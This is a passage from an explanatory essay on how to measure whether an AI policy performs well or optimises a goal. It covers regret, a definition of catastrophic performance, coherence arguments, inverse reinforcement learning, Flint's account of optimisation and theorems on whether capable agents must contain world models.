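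Fairness matters here, unlike in the tomato garden, because Altair is looking for what high-scoring policies have in common. If most of the weight is on an environment where an ordinary-looking first action ruins everything, the high scorers are the policies that happened to avoid that action, and they may have nothing else in common.

Altair hopes to avoid committing fully to a probability distribution. That would leave all four policies in the two-environment table unranked unless the evaluator compared them by worst score or largest regret.

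### How good is 0.6?

A ranking doesn't say whether even the best policy does well. Generalist's 0.6 in environment 2 is close to the best attainable score, but its 0.6 in environment 1 is well short. Altair measures the distance from ideal performance, and regret does the same within each environment. (Regret has another use in theory, because some theorems recover a policy's model of the world from a bound on its regret.)

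A policy's average score can be compared with either of two ideals, however. At even odds, a policy that always matched the best attainable score in each environment would average 0.85. If the four policies in the table are the only ones available, the best average is Leaning's 0.65. The difference of 0.2 comes from having to choose one policy before knowing which environment it will face. An evaluator who demands 0.85 is therefore requiring information that may not have been available to the policy.

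A more lenient standard requires only that the policy eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Leike and Hutter report that no policy can achieve this in every computable environment. A weaker version, in which the shortfall averaged over time must shrink to zero, is achievable, but they doubt it's a good standard. A policy can meet it by entering a trap where rewards are poor and nothing better is possible. It may also have to explore so much that it takes actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

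Distance from the ideal also doesn't distinguish a policy that helps too little from one that does harm. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs to know what would have happened without the policy. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0.1 in environment 1 and 0.55 in environment 2. Subtracting these from a policy's scores gives its improvement in each environment.

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
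|---|---|---|
| Specialist | +0.9 | −0.55 |
| Leaning | +0.7 | −0.05 |
| Generalist | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Opposite | −0.1 | +0.15 |

Generalist is the only policy that improves on doing nothing in both environments. Leaning, which had the smallest regret, is slightly worse than doing nothing in environment 2. An evaluator who cares about the average would still prefer Leaning to doing nothing whenever the probability of environment 1 is above 1/15.

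Subtracting a fixed amount in each environment never changes the ranking of policies by expected score, so for that ranking the comparison point only determines which policies count as doing well. But it can change a worst-case ranking. The worst score compares every result with zero, while the largest regret compares it with the best attainable score. The two rules differ only in this comparison point, which is why one favours Generalist and the other favours Leaning.

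An evaluator can also use a reference policy other than doing nothing. A 2015 study of programs that learned to play video games set 0 at the score of random play and 1 at the score of a human player. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that random actions change almost nothing in some environments, such as the building game Minecraft, but could be disastrous in others. Kosoy has proposed comparing an agent with one that always lets a human decide. The evaluator has to defend the choice of reference policy, just as with the reference distribution used to calculate Yudkowsky's bits.

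### Baseline and orthogonal value

A single reference point can show that a policy did harm, but not how serious the harm was. A robot that knocks over a vase and one that destroys a city both do worse than no robot. Marklund and colleagues therefore use two reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is the expected value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, including whatever people would do themselves.

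For the other point they chose the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$, which is the expected value of a trajectory that is statistically independent of anyone's preferences and whose distribution has the shortest possible description. They also considered the worst possible outcome, but rejected it because only a malicious agent would aim for that. They are concerned with agents that cause damage while pursuing something else, as people harm animals when they cut down a rainforest.

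Performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic, for a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

A value of $\eta=0$ means only that the agent did no better than the baseline, and $\eta=1$ means that it wiped out the entire difference between the baseline and a world indifferent to what people want. The broken vase corresponds to a tiny $\eta$. Because the scale has two fixed points, multiplying all the state values by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves $\eta$ unchanged.

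The paper calculates the baseline value and the orthogonal value for a grid of 48 by 48 cells. The reward is high near a "seek" cell and low near an "avoid" cell, both placed at random. People have already been at work, so the world starts fairly close to the seek cell. If nobody deploys an agent, the world moves one step closer with probability 0.8 at each time step until it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from later progress. The orthogonal value is 0, because a trajectory that ignores the locations of the two cells is as likely to be near one as the other.

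An agent that scores 3.9 is therefore 0.5-catastrophic, and one that scores 0 is 1-catastrophic. An agent that froze the world in its starting position would score 4.1, which is 0.47-catastrophic, even though it would destroy nothing that already existed. The scale counts the loss of expected future progress in the same way as the loss of past achievements.

It also applies to expected performance. An agent with an even chance of leaving the baseline intact or reducing it to the orthogonal value is 0.5-catastrophic, as is one that is certain to destroy half the difference between the two. Large gains can also hide a risk, as they did for the careful gambler. An agent that scored 9 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise would average 8.1, which is above the baseline, so its performance wouldn't count as harmful.

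Marklund and colleagues admit that nobody would recognise a catastrophe on a small grid. They defend the word with an example from Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time building a city. One very simple distribution fills every cell of the world with a random block, another leaves the whole world as empty air, and neither contains a city. Describing a good city takes a longer program, so a trajectory with the shortest description almost certainly lacks one. It almost certainly also lacks the player's worst nightmare, in their example a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders, which would take a long description too. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but far above the worst case.

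The definition works only when the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value. This condition could fail in a world that is already terrible and getting worse, where a trajectory unrelated to anyone's preferences might be an improvement. The orthogonal value also depends on the programming language, as universal intelligence does. In a contrived language, the ideal city could have the shortest description, which could make the orthogonal value as high as possible. Marklund and colleagues dismiss such languages as pathological and expect all common languages to give similar results in Minecraft, but they leave open whether there is a fundamental reason for this.

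## Whether every policy optimises something

For any policy, we can define a performance measure on which no other policy does better. Calling a policy an optimiser is therefore uninformative unless we restrict which measures count.

Two kinds of measure cause the trouble. One gives every state the same value. If A, B, C and D are all worth 5, then Steady, Late, Early and Gambler each total 20 over four steps, and so does every other policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, met this problem when they tried to work out an agent's reward from its optimal behaviour. They found that a large set of rewards fits any observed policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for the state rewards $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

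$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under the action, and $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the policy's discounted total reward from each state. The condition requires that taking $a$ once and then returning to the policy never gives a higher total than following the policy throughout. If all the rewards are equal, the left side is zero for every policy, so every policy satisfies the condition.

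The other kind of measure is based on what the policy did. An evaluator watches what happens, then gives 1 to the trajectory that occurred and 0 to all others. Early spends three steps in A and the rest in D, so it scores 1, the highest possible score. This measure distinguishes between policies, since Steady and Late score 0, but the evaluator could have made a measure that gave Early the top score whatever Early had done.

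Chance makes little difference, because Gambler can always tie for best. If both of its possible trajectories are worth 1, it scores 1, as does a policy that stays in A. But no average of trajectory scores makes Gambler better than both "A for ever" and "D for ever", because its score lies midway between theirs.

An evaluator can also copy a state ordering from a system's behaviour. If the system never returns to a state it has left, it always climbs when the states are ranked in the order it visited them. Early's fall from A to D then counts as a climb. This doesn't work for a system that alternates between A and D, because whichever state ranks higher, the system keeps leaving it for the lower one. Altair's group Dovetail lists the problem among the difficult cases in *Defining optimization*. The group doesn't consider it a serious challenge, but expects a good definition to handle it.

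### Shah's argument

Coherence arguments try to show that a sensible agent will act as if it maximised expected utility. Suppose someone would pay to exchange A for B, B for C and C for A. After three exchanges they are back where they started, with less money. To rule out such losses, an agent has to rank its options consistently, and similar arguments about gambles lead to a utility function. Some people concluded that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) explains goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

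Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the conclusion doesn't follow. Fernandez reconstructs his reasoning in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

The first premise holds even if we consider what the policy would do in situations that never arise. Suppose an agent earns a point each time it takes the action the policy would take after the history so far, and no point for any other action. An agent that follows the policy earns every possible point, so even a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser by this standard. If a run can end early, the agent must also stop earning points after its first departure from the policy. Otherwise, if the policy always switches the agent off at step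 1, the agent could earn more by staying on.

There is also a reply to anyone who claims to have exploited the twitching robot. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, compares the robot to a traveller who buys three flights and ends up back at home. The traveller has paid to go in a circle but doesn't mind, because they wanted the trip. The robot might likewise care about whole histories and not only about where it ends up.

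Fernandez considers Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. Grace defends a weaker connection, on which coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. This is compatible with the logical point, which AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts. Another argument is that people usually select policies by grading later outcomes, which weeds out policies that run in circles. This is a good reason to expect goals about outcomes, but it comes from how people select policies, not from the axioms.

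For performance measures, the most important reply is the one in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). The paper argues that coherence concerns whether a policy maximises utility over some specific thing, such as the final state of the world, rather than over anything at all. It adds that Shah, by his own account, knew his claim was misleading in isolation and used it to make a different point. Shah's logic is correct, but it applies to an evaluator who accepts any measure, and most evaluators have reasons to be more selective.

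### Restricting the measure

Suppose the evaluator scores only states, and only the last state counts. In a single environment with a single starting point, every policy is then optimal under some measure, because the evaluator can score any end state highest. The policy Early ends in D, for example, so it is optimal under a measure that scores D as 1 and every other state as 0.

Adding up state values is a little stricter. Suppose a policy can choose any of the four states at each of four steps. The highest possible total is four times the highest state value, so a policy reaches it only if every state it visits has that value. Late visits C and A, and is optimal if those two have equal values, higher than those of B and D. A policy that visits all four states is optimal only if all four have the same value, so only a constant measure makes it optimal. But an evaluator can get around this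 by including the step number in the state. The policy then visits "A at step 1", "B at step 2" and so on, and a copied measure can give those four the highest value. Adding up state values also rules out some good goals, such as temporal-logic goals about the order of events, unless the state keeps a record of those events.

Another remedy is to choose the measure before watching the policy. If an evaluator has already decided that A is best, it doesn't matter that Early would be optimal for someone who wanted D. People normally grade things this way, and it largely solves the problem when the question is whether a policy optimises one particular goal. It is less useful for discovering a goal that nobody had thought of.

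Even a measure fixed in advance can be trivial. It may be constant, or it may score only things that no policy can affect, so the evaluator should check that some available policy would do worse. Fixing a long list of measures in advance doesn't help much. There are 256 ways to spend four steps among four states, and a list with a measure copied from each will always contain a match for what the policy does.

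Requiring a simple goal, as Kosoy's measure does, rules out long lists, because a measure copied from a long and arbitrary trajectory is about as long as the trajectory. But the constant measure and "keep twitching" are both very short. A length limit therefore rules out copied measures only when the behaviour is complicated, and a limit that is too tight also excludes real goals that need long descriptions. An evaluator can rule out the constant measure separately by requiring a goal to predict behaviour better than chance, as maximum entropy goal-directedness does.

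### Success from many starting points

A single trajectory shows what a policy does from one starting state. With more starting states, the same measure has more behaviour to fit.

The theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* is about deterministic environments in which only the final state has value. The paper's main example is a policy that never moves, in an environment where every state is reachable from every other. If the policy starts in A, it stays there although it could have reached D, so it can be optimal only if A is worth at least as much as D. If it starts in D, the same reasoning requires D to be worth at least as much as A. This holds for every pair of states, so the policy is optimal only under a constant measure, which gives every state the same value.

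More generally, suppose a policy ends in X from one start when it could have reached Y, and ends in Y from another start when it could have reached X. The policy can then be optimal only if X and Y have equal value. The theorem states that a policy is optimal only for constant values exactly when a chain of these equalities links all the final states. For example, suppose a policy stays put in A and B, but goes from C to A and from D to B. A and B must have equal value, but the policy is still optimal for a measure that ranks both above C and D.

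The result also covers nearly optimal policies. If the policy that never moves is always within 0.1 of the best attainable value, the values of A and D can differ by at most 0.1.

All this depends on giving no value to the earlier steps. If the evaluator can reward those steps freely, copied measures become possible again. The essay compares this to electric fields, which can take any form if charges are put in the right places, but must obey strict rules in empty space. The proof also requires the policy to see the whole state. And a ranking of final states can express a caretaker's sensible aim of leaving things as they were only if each state includes a record of how things stood at the start.

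Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed. Flint applies this definition to the policy and its environment as one system, without asking which part is doing the optimising. The table shows how he classifies some simple cases.

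| System | Target | After a disturbance | Optimising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | the bottom | the ball rolls back down | yes |
| Capped bottle of water | water inside, as at the start | an escaped molecule stays outside | no |
| Moving billiard balls | none | the balls come to rest elsewhere | no |
| Satellite in orbit | none | the satellite stays in its new orbit | no |
| The universe | greatest disorder, which covers nearly all configurations | disorder returns | very weakly at most |

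Daniel Filan proposed the bottle cap as a problem for earlier definitions. Suppose a bottle holds 100 water molecules and, without the cap, each would be equally likely to end up inside or outside. Keeping them all inside then scores 100 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Flint does not count the bottle as an optimising system because the water starts inside and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

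The definition also rules out measures copied from the outcome. After billiard balls stop, someone could declare their positions to be the target, but if we ran the table again and nudged one ball, the balls would stop somewhere else.

Flint's other example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still converges on the right answer. Flint says the first guess can be any number, but in the program he prints, a guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of 100 makes the numbers grow without limit. This fits his more general remark that every basin of attraction has a boundary.

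The vacuum cleaner from the beginning shows how the test applies to a policy. Its two-square world has eight states, and in two of them both squares are clean. The simple rule reaches one of those two states from all eight. A cleaner that plays back a recording (suck, move right, suck) does so from six. It succeeds from all four states in which it starts on the left, but when it starts on the right it never visits the left square, so it succeeds only from the two states where that square is already clean. If someone drops dirt after the recording has finished, the dirt stays there, whereas the simple rule keeps moving between the squares and will find it.

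A review posted under Flint's essay calls the condition about disturbances redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system in its basin gives it a new starting point. This is correct if the starting points include every state of the policy's memory. But an evaluator who varies only the environment would miss the recording's weakness, so disturbances are worth testing separately.

A ball in a valley still counts as optimising, which strikes many people as wrong. Dovetail accepts this result in *Defining optimization*, which treats systems with simple attractors as boring optimisers and agents as the more interesting class. This seems reasonable. Copied measures failed because they left no system out, and a definition that admits the ball but excludes the billiard balls and the bottle avoids that fault. Flint also treats robustness as a matter of degree, which helps separate dull cases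 from impressive ones. A barrier will stop the ball, but a capable robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. The robot also adds weaknesses, since changing a single bit of its code might disable it.

Flint's and Dovetail's accounts also face the objection that nothing optimises for ever. Flint notes that any sealed system eventually runs out of usable energy, and suggests specifying a time limit or assuming an outside source of power. Dovetail suggests that optimisation may be a temporary property of a trajectory.

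### Success in several environments

The more important complaint in the review of Flint's essay is that Flint's definition leaves out learning, which an agent needs if it is to steer a whole class of universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Suppose someone swaps the vacuum cleaner's controls, so that "move right" sends it left. If the vacuum cleaner starts on the left, the simple rule makes it clean that square and then try to move right for ever. The rule succeeded from every starting state in the old environment, but it can't learn that the controls have changed.

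Testing a policy in several environments also makes it harder to invent a goal after the fact. Suppose A and D are both reachable in each of two environments, and a policy ends in A in the first and in D in the second. The policy did worse than it could have in the second environment if A ranks higher, and in the first if D ranks higher, so it can be optimal in both only if A and D rank equally. With either environment alone, the evaluator could have explained the result by ranking its end state highest.

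A policy that brings about A in one environment and D in another, when both are reachable in each, can still be optimal under an ordering that ties A and D. With five environments, and all four states reachable in each, there are 1,024 possible patterns of final states. Only four of them, one for each state, are optimal under an ordering without ties. If ties are allowed, 784 are, because a pattern that leaves out even one state fits the ordering that ranks that state last and ties the other three. Some ties reflect real preferences, as when someone would be equally happy with tea or coffee, but an evaluator who allows ties freely loses most of the benefit of testing in extra environments.

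The argument also depends on the environments sharing one set of states, as Altair requires. If the description of a state includes its environment, "A in the first" and "D in the second" can both be best, and the evaluator can again be chosen to match whatever the policy does.

A policy can also seem to lack a goal because it lacks information. Suppose the left button leads to A and the right button to D in the first environment, these are swapped in the second, and nothing tells the policy which environment it is in. A policy that always presses left reaches A in one environment and D in the other, as does a policy that always presses right. Neither is optimal in both environments under an ordering that ranks A and D differently, but no policy could be. The test is therefore informative only when some policy could have found out which environment it was in.

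Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same method to find a goal. For each environment, Amin and Singh work out which rewards would make the observed behaviour optimal, and they keep only the rewards that fit every environment. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y and prefer shortest paths that pass through it. When new walls put x at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that it values y too. If its discount factor is 0.8 and no other square gives a reward, then y must be worth at least a fifth as much as x, since $0.8^7\approx0.21$.

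An experimenter who can build any environment can find an agent's reward for every state, up to a choice of zero and unit. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. The experimenter then values the remaining states by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of gambles between the best and the worst, using the agent's behaviour instead of stated preferences. Because many tests fit into a single environment, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

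Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh simulated one who could only add walls to a 10 by 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square. An effective method was to choose a series of mazes, each intended to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

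A constant reward makes any behaviour optimal in any environment, so testing a policy in more mazes can't rule it out. Amin and Singh therefore exclude it by definition. The method can then show that a policy optimises none of the remaining rewards, because the policy may behave too inconsistently across environments for any of them to fit.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, get a sharper result for agents that earn a bonus for randomness as well as the ordinary reward. Many rewards still fit a policy observed in a single environment. With four states and three actions, for example, there are 12 reward values to find but only eight independent probabilities to observe, so four values remain free. If policies are observed in two environments whose dynamics or discount factors differ enough, at most one reward fits both, apart from an added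 constant. The bonus also means that a constant reward no longer makes every policy optimal, because an agent that earns it would act at random.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a single environment that changes over time can replace several, if the agent adapts to the changes. It also warns that people don't follow this idealised model. When no reward fits a person's behaviour, the person may still have a goal but make mistakes that the model doesn't allow for.

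## What a high score shows about how a policy works inside

A policy that brings about the same outcome in many different environments must somehow respond to the differences between them, but it can do so without containing a model of the world or using one to plan. The vacuum cleaner in the two-square world gets the best possible score for clean squares with a rule that refers only to the square underneath it. Several researchers have tried to find out which kinds of high score would show that a policy has more internal structure than this.

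### The agent structure problem

Scott Garrabrant asked in a short 2019 post whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth described his own version of the question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress. Altair led a team of six that worked on the problem for a few months in 2024.

Their working hypothesis is that an agent has a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. The agent starts with an uninformed world model and updates it as observations come in. Altair expects many structures to fit this description without being ideal maximisers of expected utility. The conjecture is that a policy must have such a structure if it performs well enough for long enough and can be specified briefly enough.

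Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* explains why either result would matter in practice. If the conjecture is mostly true, observers could tell from a system's performance that it is at least somewhat agentic. If it is false, some systems could perform reliably in a wide range of environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects that such systems would be less dangerous.

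To state the conjecture more exactly, Altair supposes that every policy has a degree of agent structure, $\text{struct}(\pi)$, between 0 and 1. An ideal agent has 1, and a look-up table perhaps 0. He then wants a function $\epsilon$ such that

$$\text{struct}(\pi)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon(t,\delta,n)$$

for every policy that has run for $t$ steps, falls short of ideal performance by at most $\delta$, and has a description no longer than $n$. Setting $\epsilon$ to 1 everywhere makes this true but useless. The hope is that $\epsilon$ shrinks to nothing as the test gets longer and stricter:

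$$\text{for every } n,\qquad \lim_{t\to\infty,\ \delta\to 0}\epsilon(t,\delta,n)=0$$

(Altair's post has $\delta$ going to infinity, which must be a slip, since $\delta$ is a shortfall.) Altair requires the length limit $n$ to be large enough for at least one agent's description to fit.

The raw score wouldn't work in place of $\delta$, because raising the threshold would eventually exclude every policy. The claim that all remaining policies are agents would then be true only because none remained. Using the gap from the ideal avoids this, provided that some policy short enough to qualify can get close to the ideal.

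It also matters whether the gap is a total or an average over time. If a policy blunders for 100 steps and then acts perfectly, its total gap stops growing, while its average gap shrinks towards zero. Altair considers a version in which $\delta$ stays fixed and only $t$ grows. This version is fairly plausible for totals, because a policy with a bounded total gap can make only a limited number of mistakes of any given size. With averages, a crude rule that is right nine times out of ten could keep passing indefinitely.

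Altair hesitates to call the statement even a conjecture, because he hasn't yet defined $\text{struct}$ or specified the performance measure.

### Look-up tables and wall-followers

*When does external behaviour imply internal structure*, from a project on the same problem, begins with the numbers 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221 and so on. A reader can notice that every term ends in 1 without knowing the rule that generates them. The rule is to read the previous term aloud, so that 1211 becomes "one 1, one 2, two 1s", or 111221. A program that applies this rule and a program that stores only the first nine terms give the same answers until they are asked for the tenth.

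A look-up table can imitate any policy over a finite time in the same way, but a limit on description length restricts how many steps the table can cover. Suppose each observation is a single bit and the table stores one bit for the action after each possible sequence. A million bits are then enough for 18 steps and a billion bits for 28, so making the table a thousand times longer adds only ten steps. If $n$ is fixed and $t$ keeps growing, a complete table soon exceeds the length limit.

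But a table needs rows only for sequences that actually occur. In a class of 50 deterministic environments, each with a fixed starting state, a deterministic policy encounters at most 50 different histories at any step, so a table for 1,000 steps needs at most 50,000 rows. A limit on length rules out tables only if the environment class is varied enough that memorising it would take a table longer than the limit.

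A limit on length does not exclude short policies that aren't agents. Altair's example is the rule "keep to the left wall", which solves every maze that has no loops. The passages of such a maze branch like a tree. Someone who keeps a hand on the wall walks into each dead end and back out, using each passage at most once in each direction, so they must reach the exit. (In a maze with loops, someone who starts with a hand on a free-standing block of wall may circle it forever.) If the measure is whether the policy ever gets out, the wall-follower's gap is zero in the long run. It therefore stays in the filtered set no matter how long the test is or how small the permitted gap, so $\epsilon$ can't go to zero.

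A stricter measure would count steps. Suppose each maze has one junction, with the exit 3 steps down one branch and a dead end 20 steps down the other, and the exit is equally often on the left and right. The wall-follower takes either 3 steps or 43, an average of 23. A policy that goes 3 steps to the left, and turns back if it finds no exit, takes 3 or 9, an average of 6. The stricter measure rules out the wall-follower, but the policy that beats it is also a short rule with no map or planning. To force a policy to keep a map, the evaluator would also need a more demanding class of mazes.

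Altair acknowledges that his limit leaves out how hard it is to score well on the measure. An easy measure might give the maximum score to any policy that got its first few actions right. He suggests two ways to make the test harder. One, taken from Wentworth, is to score parts of the world increasingly far from the policy. The other is to enlarge the environment class, because a finite table will eventually run out of rows, while an agent may be able to generalise.

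### Reading transition probabilities off choices

Altair also lists other theorems one could try to prove, stronger or weaker than the limit statement. One is that well-performing policies end up containing a model of their particular environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. Their "world model" is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

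In this setting, an evaluator gives the policy a goal, and the policy chooses actions based on the goal and the history so far. The basic goals are to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, now, at the next step, or eventually. The evaluator can chain these into a sequence, and can offer several sequences as alternatives. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, a good robot looks for the engineer.

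Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal up to some depth, the policy succeeds with a probability of at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best attainable. Here $\delta$ is a proportion, whereas in Altair's statement it is a difference in scores. They don't assume that the policy has consistent preferences or works in any particular way.

Offering alternatives lets an observer read probabilities from behaviour. Suppose the observer wants to know $p$, the chance that pressing a button in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The policy must return to $s$ and press the button ten times in all, and it may choose between two goals:

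- press the button straight away, then reach $s'$ at most $k$ times in the ten trials
- pull a lever first, then reach $s'$ more than $k$ times in the ten trials

The initial press or pull is there so that the policy's first action reveals which goal it has chosen. It doesn't help with either goal.

If $p$ is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. An optimal policy therefore pulls the lever when $k$ is 2 and presses the button when $k$ is 3. An observer who raises $k$ one step at a time sees the choice switch at 3, which is the median number of successes. The observer can then estimate $p$ by subtracting a half from the switching point and dividing by the number of trials, which gives 0.25 here. With 100 trials, the switch comes at 30 and the estimate is 0.295.

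A less reliable policy may switch slightly too early or too late. If $\delta$ is 0.5, it may choose the less likely goal only when that goal is at least half as likely as the other. The switch can come anywhere from 2 to 4 with ten trials, and from 28 to 32 with 100 trials. The second range is much narrower as a proportion of the number of trials.

The general bound for a policy that meets the condition up to depth $n$ is

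$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimate. Each trial uses two sub-goals and the opening action adds one, so 100 trials need a depth of 201. The table gives the largest possible error when $p$ is 0.3.

| Depth | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

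Richens and colleagues conclude that even a policy with a high failure rate must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. This is correct, but the condition is more demanding than a failure rate of 0.9 suggests. One of the two alternatives always has at least an even chance, so at a depth of 2,001 the policy must still succeed at least 5% of the time. Suppose a policy always chooses the right alternative but slips on 1% of its sub-goals. Its chance of finishing without a slip is about 13% of the best attainable at a depth of 201, and about two in a billion at 2,001. For such a policy, the guaranteed limit on the error is lowest, at 0.11, at a depth of about 100, and rises beyond that. The observer may still get a good estimate, because the procedure uses only the first action, but the theorem no longer guarantees one.

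The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, then even with a perfect policy and 1,000 trials, the error could be about 0.001, which is as large as $p$. A policy can therefore satisfy the condition while encoding no information about an unlikely accident.

### Why goals of depth one aren't enough

The formula divides by zero when the depth is 1, so it doesn't settle whether policies with only immediate goals need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that they don't. A policy that is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step" has to know only which action is most likely to lead to one of those states.

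Suppose a button and a lever can each lead to A, and the policy always presses the button when its goal is to reach A next. The button might lead to A with probability 0.9 and the lever with probability 0.2. Both probabilities might instead be 0.02, in which case the policy can choose either. Richens and colleagues use the second possibility in their proof. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so we can't use any set of choices to bound any single probability.

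Choices at depth one reveal at most an ordering of the actions. Longer goals add a scale, because the observer knows how the binomial distribution turns each value of $p$ into odds for "at most $k$". Von Neumann and Morgenstern similarly used gambles to turn a ranking of outcomes into numbers. Both the length of the goals and the freedom to vary $k$ are therefore essential to this result. A policy that was excellent at one long goal and useless at the rest would reveal very little. But the policy doesn't need to handle every goal of a given depth, because for each probability the proof uses only a small family of goals that differ in $k$.

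### The experiment

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount of data. They then applied a simpler version of the procedure to the agents' choices. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

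| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any $\delta$ below 1, but the procedure still worked. Richens and colleagues also found that agents with more training could handle longer goals at the same average failure rate, and that the procedure's error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that length, as in the theorem.

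However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and planned with those estimates. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent by watching its choices, but the experimenters had designed these agents to use a model. It is therefore no evidence about whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

The figures suggest that the procedure recovers the agent's beliefs almost exactly. Beyond a depth of about 100, longer goals hardly reduce the error, but more training data does. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the error that remains (if the reported average leaves out impossible outcomes). Richens and colleagues also explain that their theorem still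 holds if the policy does well according to its own model instead of in the real world. The observer then recovers the policy's model, including its mistakes.

### What it means to contain a model

Richens and colleagues locate the model in the policy as a whole, that is, in the complete list of what it would do for each goal and history. They say their theorem doesn't show that the policy uses a model to plan. A look-up table could meet their condition if it listed good actions for enough goals and histories. An observer could then recover the transition probabilities from it by the same procedure, although the table doesn't calculate or predict anything. The theorem establishes that the information is present, which is one part of what Altair wants from a world model. It doesn't show that the policy plans, and the values are supplied from outside with each new goal.

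The result is still stronger than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which has a similar slogan, that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps a system as orderly as possible must act deterministically. A controller that takes the same action in every state also acts deterministically, but nobody would call it a model of the system.

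The original proof assumes a finite environment whose probabilities never change and in which every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the policy acts deterministically and sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to policies that act at random and to policies that see only part of the state. But if all states look alike to the policy, the best policies don't depend on the transition probabilities, so no observer can recover those probabilities from the policy.

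Requiring the condition to hold for every goal is also stricter than most performance measures, which average over tasks. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that low average regret is enough. The proof turns prediction into a series of two-way bets. Low regret limits how often a policy can take the worse side of a bet, so the policy must be able to distinguish situations where different sides are better. If it observes only part of the state, it needs a memory that works somewhat like a set of beliefs. A policy can have low average regret and still fail on tasks with little weight, so the choice of weights determines which parts of the world it has to represent.

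Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Richens and Tom Everitt had shown in 2024 that a policy with low regret across enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together when someone presses a switch. A policy can plan for any goal about the two without knowing which one sets off the other, but it needs to know this if someone might unplug the lamp.

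In those proofs about goals, the policy is also told explicitly what it has to do. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes such labels, so the policy sees only its own trajectory and has to work out from it which situation it is in. The policy must then hold whatever it learns about the environment in its memory, which is closer to Altair's picture of a model that starts out ignorant and updates.

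### Policies that keep up as the world grows

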